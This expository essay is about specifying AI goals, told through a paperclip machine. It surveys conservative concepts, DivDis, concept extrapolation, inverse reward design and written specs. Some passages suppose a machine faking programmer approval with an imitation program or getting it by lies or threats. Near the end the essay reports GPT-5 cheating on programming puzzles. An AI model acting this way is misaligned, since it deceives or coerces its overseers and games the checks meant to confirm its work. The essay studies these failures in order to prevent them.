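### Definitions with a list of exceptions

Suppose the designer first tells the machine to make "anything that looks or behaves like a paperclip". The machine prints photographs, so she excludes pictures. It then runs simulations, so she excludes those too. Next it builds electrical circuits that behave like clips. After each exception, the machine switches to whatever is easiest to make among the things that still count. Unless she can inspect its plans, she finds out what that is when the machine starts making it.

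Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes the same difficulty for an AI that has to make a safe burrito. If the trainers show it a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin and label it "not a burrito", the AI may learn to leave out botulinum toxin but still use ricin. If they add an example with ricin, it may still use radioactive iodine.

A broader exception, such as "no poisons" or "no simulations", covers cases that nobody has listed, but it is another category with disputed cases. For example, a steel prototype that an engineer bends to predict how production clips will wear is arguably a simulation of them, although it holds paper well. Exceptions work better when the original definition is narrow, because there is less to exclude.

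### Concepts that stay close to the examples

Arbital's alternative is to have the AI learn a conservative concept, which is a simple rule that admits as few things as possible. It explains this with a guessing game in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 satisfy somebody's rule and 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" fits these answers, but it admits 50 of the numbers from 1 to 100. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" admits nine, and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" admits seven. A list of the four positive examples admits only those four, but it isn't a simple rule, and an AI that used such a list for burritos could never make a fifth burrito after seeing four.

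A reader on Arbital suggests that this is just a classifier with a large penalty for false positives, which one could train to minimize

loss = (1 − λ)(100 × FP + FN) + λ × complexity.

Here FP is the rate at which the rule admits things it shouldn't, FN is the rate at which it rejects things it should admit, and λ sets the importance of simplicity. But a program can measure these rates only on labeled objects. If none of them is a simulated clip, a rule that admits simulated clips has the same FP and FN as one that doesn't, so the factor of 100 makes no difference. The program then picks whichever rule is simpler. A conservative learner also has to consider how many unlabeled things a rule would admit.

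If the firm shows such a learner five steel clips from its warehouse, the learner should count a sixth steel clip of about the same size as a paperclip, but it has no reason to count a simulated one. The category has to depend on the objects rather than their images, because a poisoned burrito can look the same on camera as a safe one.

Arbital also describes conservative planning, in which the AI prefers familiar methods. It would make a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them rather than building a nanomachine. If an unusual step seemed much better, it could flag that step for a person to check. The paperclip machine would bend wire in an ordinary press and report a plan to use the office computer before carrying it out.

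None of this limits how many clips the machine makes. Arbital applies conservatism to Hibbard's old proposal to train an AI on smiling faces. The AI might then produce smiles only on real human heads that feel pleasure, but still do it by giving people heroin and breeding more of them through pregnancy. Arbital says only that this is closer to what the designers wanted than filling the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

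A conservative rule can also have loopholes. In *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, Armstrong (2017) imagines a system that fills burritos with nanomachines to filter out some of their carbon-12, which would leave a larger share of radioactive carbon-14. A commenter objects that ordinary burritos don't contain nanomachines. Armstrong agrees but replies that the rule already allows burritos with metal in them. Similarly, a machine could combine the thinnest wire, the softest steel and the widest bends in its examples. Each property would be within the normal range, but the clip might not hold anything.

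Arbital considers treating a candidate as exceptional if it is the only one inside the boundary with the property the AI is looking for. It notes that every event the AI plans is special in at least one way, because the AI planned it.

Christiano (2016) is pessimistic about relying on the AI to extend the word "burrito" to new cases as its designers would. But he objects that they could instead define a burrito as whatever some process that they can actually run would accept, given enough time. An agent that can recognize things that are definitely burritos could then earn its reward by making those, and the designers wouldn't need a special theory of conservative concepts.

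For paperclips, the process could be a panel of stationers with a week to examine each object. An agent that expected the panel to argue about simulated clips would do better to submit steel ones. This assumes that the panel is hard to fool and that the reward for a clear case is at least as good as the gamble on a disputed one. An agent that could submit a billion simulated clips as easily as one steel clip might still submit the simulated ones.

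### Finding the disputed cases and asking about them

A machine that accepts only objects closely resembling its examples will reject plastic clips if it has seen only steel ones. It could ask about them instead, if it could tell which cases to ask about. *Open-Category Classification* discusses classifiers that can output "I don't know" when an input is far from anything in their training set. But a clip in a new shade of green is unfamiliar without being disputed, and asking about every unfamiliar object would waste a lot of the stationer's time. It would be more useful to ask about objects that count as paperclips under some reasonable interpretations of the word but not others.

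*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, a method for finding such objects. The paper gives the example of a classifier whose training images show cows only on grass and camels only on sand. The classifier could get perfect results in training by learning to recognize either the animals or the backgrounds. Ordinary training produces one of these solutions without revealing the other.

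DivDis trains a single network with two or more outputs, called heads. Each head has to label the training pictures correctly. The heads also see unlabeled pictures, and training pushes their predictions on these toward statistical independence. If ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the predictions of two heads, training tries to reduce their mutual information,

I(ŷ₁; ŷ₂) = D(P(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) ‖ P(ŷ₁) × P(ŷ₂)),

where D is the divergence that de Blanc used to compare world models. It is zero when knowing one head's prediction doesn't help anyone guess the other's. Simply rewarding disagreement wouldn't do, because one head could always give the opposite answer to the other while relying on the same feature.

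The program then finds the pictures on which the heads differ most, and a person labels them. One labeled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to show which head recognizes animals.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a set of bird pictures in which every waterbird in training appeared over water and every landbird over land. On the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst, DivDis was 82.4% accurate, while three other ways of combining two models were between 33% and 36% accurate. With four labeled pictures from the new setting, DivDis also beat two methods that used 128 labeled pictures.

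The results were less impressive on an ordinary collection of celebrity photographs, where DivDis scored 55.0% on the hardest group and the best competing method scored 81.1%. But that method needed group labels to reach its score. When the researchers tuned it for average accuracy instead, its score fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

Armstrong and his colleagues work on the same problem under the name "concept extrapolation". Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) define this in *Concept Extrapolation* as taking a concept, feature or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general one. Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, built a test called HappyFaces, described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each picture shows a face that is smiling or not, with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labeled pictures,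 the word always matches the expression.

Either way of sorting the pictures could be right, since the trainers may have wanted a system that recognizes emotions or one that reads text. A program therefore has to produce a classifier for each goal, with the help of unlabeled pictures in which the word and the face sometimes conflict. Mostly random behavior can score 0.75. For instance, two classifiers that both read the word would get this score, because one would be right every time and the other half the time.

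Aligned AI's own method scored 0.925 when only 10% of the unlabeled pictures had such a conflict, and it averaged 0.903 as the share varied from zero to 30%. DivDis tends to do best when the share is around 50%, because the word and the expression are then statistically independent.

Once the program has both classifiers, it can ask a person how to classify one frowning face marked "HAPPY". The answer also shows which of the two goals the trainers had in mind, so this is a better use of the person's time than asking for a label on every strange picture.

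The HappyFaces rules forbid competitors from splitting each picture into a face and a caption, because that would give the program a distinction it is supposed to discover. A commenter points out that a customer buying a safety product would want the engineers to use whatever they already knew. Likewise, a designer who already knows that physical and simulated paperclips differ can tell the machine to ask about that difference, without waiting for two classifier heads to find it.

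The share of conflicting pictures, or "mix rate", matters a great deal. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) assumes a minimum mix rate r. Given N unlabeled items, its method picks the roughly N × r items on which the heads already disagree most and trains the heads to disagree about them more confidently. It doesn't train them to disagree about the rest, so they are less likely to disagree where there is no real conflict.

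They compared methods on six datasets, with true mix rates from 10% to 100%. The version of ACE that assumed at least 10% did best when the true rate was 10%. The version that assumed at least 50% did best at 50% and above, but did badly below that. DivDis was at its best at 50%, and a method that rewards maximal disagreement at 100%.

Now suppose the firm gives ACE 10,000 items from its stockroom, of which three are simulated clips on an old laptop. If the designer assumes a mix rate of at least 10%, the heads must disagree about at least 1,000 items, and at least 997 of those will not be simulated clips. She could set the minimum to 0.03%, but only if she already knew roughly how rare the disputed items were. If the stockroom contains no simulated clips, the heads have no disputed items to disagree about. Both could count simulated clips as paperclips, or both could reject them, and the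 machine would never prompt anyone to settle the question.

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that methods of this kind depend heavily on the unlabeled data and can do much worse when the mixture of examples in it doesn't suit them. Adding more hypotheses didn't solve the problem in practice. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a method that doesn't need a separate set of unusual examples, which would help a designer who can't collect any.

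A maximizer makes this harder because it may invent the disputed objects itself. The HappyFaces team hopes eventually to detect a conflict from a single picture, including one the system only predicts. An agent with that ability could notice a dispute while still planning. It would also have to accept the stationer's answer, which a maximizer of expected paperclips may not do if there is even a tiny chance that the stationer misspoke.

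### Treating the stated goal as evidence

Changing how the agent plans under uncertainty is one way to keep tiny chances from dominating its decisions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a goal for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects the robot to come across dirt and grass, so she tells it to prefer dirt. She doesn't mention lava because she hasn't thought of it. A robot that takes her goal literally may drive straight through lava.

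Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the robot should treat her goal as evidence of what she wants. What she wrote presumably leads to good behavior in the places she had in mind, and it may say nothing about other places. If w̃ is the goal she wrote, M̃ is the setting she wrote it for and w is a goal she might really have, then

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w) × P(w).

The list φ̃ describes the behavior that w̃ would produce in M̃, such as how much grass the robot would cross on average. Multiplying it by the weights in w gives the value of that behavior if w is what Alice wants. The number β measures how skilled she is at writing goals, and P(w) is the robot's belief about w before it saw what she wrote. Z(w) adds up exp(β w · φ) over the behaviors that all the goals she could have written would have produced in M̃, which corrects for goals that would score well whatever she had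 written.

Suppose the stationer's real goal gives a weight of 1 to each steel clip and m to each simulated one, and that she wrote "make paperclips" with a workshop in mind that had no computer. Whatever she had written, the machine would have made some number s of steel clips there and no simulated ones. Then

w · φ̃ = 1 × s + m × 0 = s,

which is the same for every m. Z(w) doesn't depend on m either, for the same reason. Both drop out of the comparison, so the machine's belief about m stays exactly where it was. Her instruction gives it no information about simulated clips, and the formula prevents it from reading any into her words.

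To test the idea, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of the test map was lava. In the harder version, the robot couldn't see each square's terrain directly and had to work from 50 numbers per square. A robot that used the formula and planned cautiously still avoided lava that a robot that took its reward literally drove into. Both did worse when the designer's reward came from a classifier that had to label every square dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as a target.

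The caution comes from the planning rule. Maximizing the expected reward would just use the average value of m, so tiny chances would still matter too much. The robot in Lavaland instead looked for the plan with the best result under the worst plausible goal:

choose the plan that maximizes min over w of w · φ(plan).

Suppose m, the value of a simulated clip, could be 0 or 1, while a steel clip is worth 1. A plan that makes s steel clips and v simulated ones is then worth either s or s + v. If the machine judges plans by their worst case, it values this one at s, so it has no reason to make simulated clips, however many it could make.

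The rule can still go wrong when simulated clips already exist. Suppose the firm's server holds 100 of them, and the machine could melt the server down to make ten steel clips. If the machine counts up from zero, melting the server is worth 10. Leaving it alone is worth 0 in the worst case, because the simulated clips may be worthless, so the machine melts it. If the machine instead measures changes from the present situation, leaving the server alone is worth 0. Melting it is worth 10 − 100m, where m is the value of one simulated clip. That could be as low as −90, so the machine leaves the server alone.

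Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that cautious planning depends on a reference point, while maximizing expected reward doesn't. In their comparison, the best reference point was the robot's average behavior on the training map. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

They also acknowledge that a robot this cautious avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would avoid a giant pot of gold. The stationer's machine would pass up excellent plastic clips if she had only imagined steel. They think the robot will have to use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. The method also can't be uncertain about a goal it can't express, so if the machine's world model records a steel clip and a simulated one as the same thing, there is no m for it to be uncertain about.

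### Referring to what the paperclips are for

People routinely follow instructions that don't cover their situation. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an AI's goal to a contract between people, which also doesn't specify what to do in every case. Suppose an office orders 10,000 paperclips and the supplier emails it a simulation. Even if the contract never said that the clips must be physical, a judge would infer it from trade custom and the buyer's obvious reason for ordering paperclips.

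Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call these surroundings an external structure that supports the contract. They propose research on AI that can connect an incomplete instruction to that structure as people do.

Courts have also used purpose to decide whether virtual things belong to a category. In 2012, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that a virtual amulet and mask in the online game RuneScape were "goods" for the purposes of theft. Two teenagers had used violence and threats to make a younger boy give them up. The defense argued that the objects were only data, but the court reasoned that players valued them and spent time and effort to get them, and that the boy had controlled them until the teenagers took them away. Dutch courts had extended the same word to electricity in 1921.

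The court had to decide whether the boy had lost the kind of thing that theft law protects, and it could do so without deciding whether a virtual amulet is an amulet. If the teenagers had copied his amulet and left him with the original, much of the argument would have disappeared, even though the amulet would have been just as virtual. In Chalmers's terms, "goods" is virtual-inclusive in that law, but the same word in a shipping law could exclude anything virtual.

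The same reasoning leads to different answers for the stationer and the company that builds virtual offices. An AI that understood why each wanted paperclips could give both the right answer without a general theory of simulated objects.

Purpose works better as a way to interpret a limited request, and maximizing it would be a mistake. A machine whose goal is to keep as many sheets together as possible has a reason to print millions of pointless two-page documents and clip them. The machine in Bostrom's story also has no further purpose to consult.

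A court has other advantages over a machine that decides for itself what a request was for. Two sides argue before the court, and it usually rules on one event that has already happened. The machine may act on its answer a trillion times before anybody objects.

### Whether clear cases can settle disputed ones

All of these methods start with cases that people agree on. The argument about automated ontology identification is meant to show that an AI can't generalize far beyond such cases with any guarantee of safety.

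Suppose an AI learns to answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" from a set of easy cases, E₀. We ask for two guarantees. The AI must never answer "yes" when the true answer is "no", and it must correctly answer "yes" in at least one case outside E₀. We can then add the new case to the easy ones to get a larger set, E₁, and train again. The sets keep growing:

E₀ ⊂ E₁ ⊂ E₂ ⊂ …

If the process covers every case without getting stuck, the AI gets from a small set of factual questions to a correct answer for every case, including ones that would make us rethink what we meant by "diamond". The argument doesn't prove that the process gets that far, so it isn't an impossibility proof, but it does make the two guarantees look surprisingly strong.

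One objection to having the AI stop before it reaches cases that make us rethink the concept is that it can't know where to stop without knowing what we value. A surgical robot might turn a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would seem healthy, but it couldn't digest any food on Earth and would starve. Doing the same to a diamond would change nothing we care about. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would supply training examples that didn't show this difference. A paperclip is like the diamond, since the mirror image of a flat clip is the same clip turned over.

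Critics of the argument answer that the AI could classify some cases as ambiguous and choose plans that avoid them. If somebody takes a diamond apart and puts it back together atom by atom, we may not know whether it is still the same diamond. An AI guarding the diamond doesn't need to settle this, because it can choose a plan in which nobody takes the diamond apart.

This seems right for goals that an agent can reach without leaving the clear cases. A machine that has to make only 1,000 paperclips, for example, can make steel ones. Its designers still have to tell it how to treat unclear cases. They can have it treat anything ambiguous as worthless when it is choosing what to make, but this is the wrong rule when it is choosing what to destroy, as the case of the server with 100 simulated clips showed. One critic gives the example of making sure that nobody is burning in a volcano. An AI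 can do this without a complete definition of a person, but only by keeping everything that might be a person out of the volcano.

The dog is a harder case for the critics, because the AI has to notice the ambiguity before it can decline to answer. An AI trained by someone who knew nothing about mirror-image molecules might treat the dog as an easy case. So letting the AI leave cases unanswered removes the need for a complete boundary, but the AI may still fail to recognize which cases those are.

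### Who the programmers are

Whether the machine asks people or defers to their purposes, it must know whose answer matters. Suppose its goal is to make whatever the programmers would accept as a paperclip. "Programmer" is also a category with disputed cases, such as somebody who left the firm last year or an apprentice who started yesterday. The machine might write a program that imitates a programmer and approves everything. It can't ask the programmers whether the imitation is one of them without first knowing who they are.

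The firm could define the programmers as the people whom the board recognizes as programmers, but then the machine has to identify the board's members. At some point, the firm has to name something that the machine can identify without interpreting another disputed category. Christiano's requirement that we can actually run the process helps with this. For example, the firm could require written approval from three particular employees, after a meeting that all three attend in person.

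A machine could satisfy a fixed procedure by using lies or threats to get the employees' approval, just as a plastic strawberry can fool the person at Yudkowsky's button into pressing it. Replacing "the programmers" with a signature or a password makes the instruction more definite, but it also makes the approval easier to fake.

But the regress is less serious than the original problem. The machine's goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, but it needs only a few people to answer its questions. It can ask people who are undoubtedly programmers and leave the status of the apprentice and the imitation unresolved. The firm does have to stop the machine from choosing whoever is most likely to say yes, which it can do by naming the employees in advance and requiring them to agree.

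### Written specifications and graded rubrics

Developers of language models now state much of what they want in ordinary prose. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. It explains the reasons behind many of its principles so that a model can apply them to situations the document doesn't mention. In that respect, it is closer to a contract that a court reads in light of its purpose than to a definition with exceptions.

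Developers also use rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria for grading an answer. In HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, a language model grades answers in 5,000 conversations about health using criteria that 262 physicians helped write. A rubric for paperclips might include whether the object holds ten sheets of paper and whether someone can remove it without tearing them. This replaces one vague judgment with several that are easier to check. It also excludes simulated clips if the rubric specifies real paper, but leaves the question open if nobody thought to include that.

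There is some evidence that written instructions narrow the gap between what developers want and what models do. Strict instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on programming puzzles, but they helped much less on larger software tasks, and warnings against shortcuts in data analysis made little difference. A person could have followed these instructions, so the remaining failures probably come more from what training rewarded than from the wording.

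Wording still matters when a model's specification is unclear. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote scenarios that forced a choice between principles and gave them to twelve models from four developers. They found more than 70,000 scenarios in which the models' answers diverged significantly. Strong disagreement tended to indicate a problem in the specification, such as contradictory principles or a principle that allowed several readings.

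DivDis does something similar with its heads, but here the rival interpretations come from different companies' models and the result is a list of sentences to rewrite. A stationer could ask a dozen models whether her instructions cover simulated clips, plastic clips and one-tonne statues, and add a sentence wherever they disagreed. She would get no warning if all twelve made the same wrong assumption, and she would still have to think of asking about the statue.
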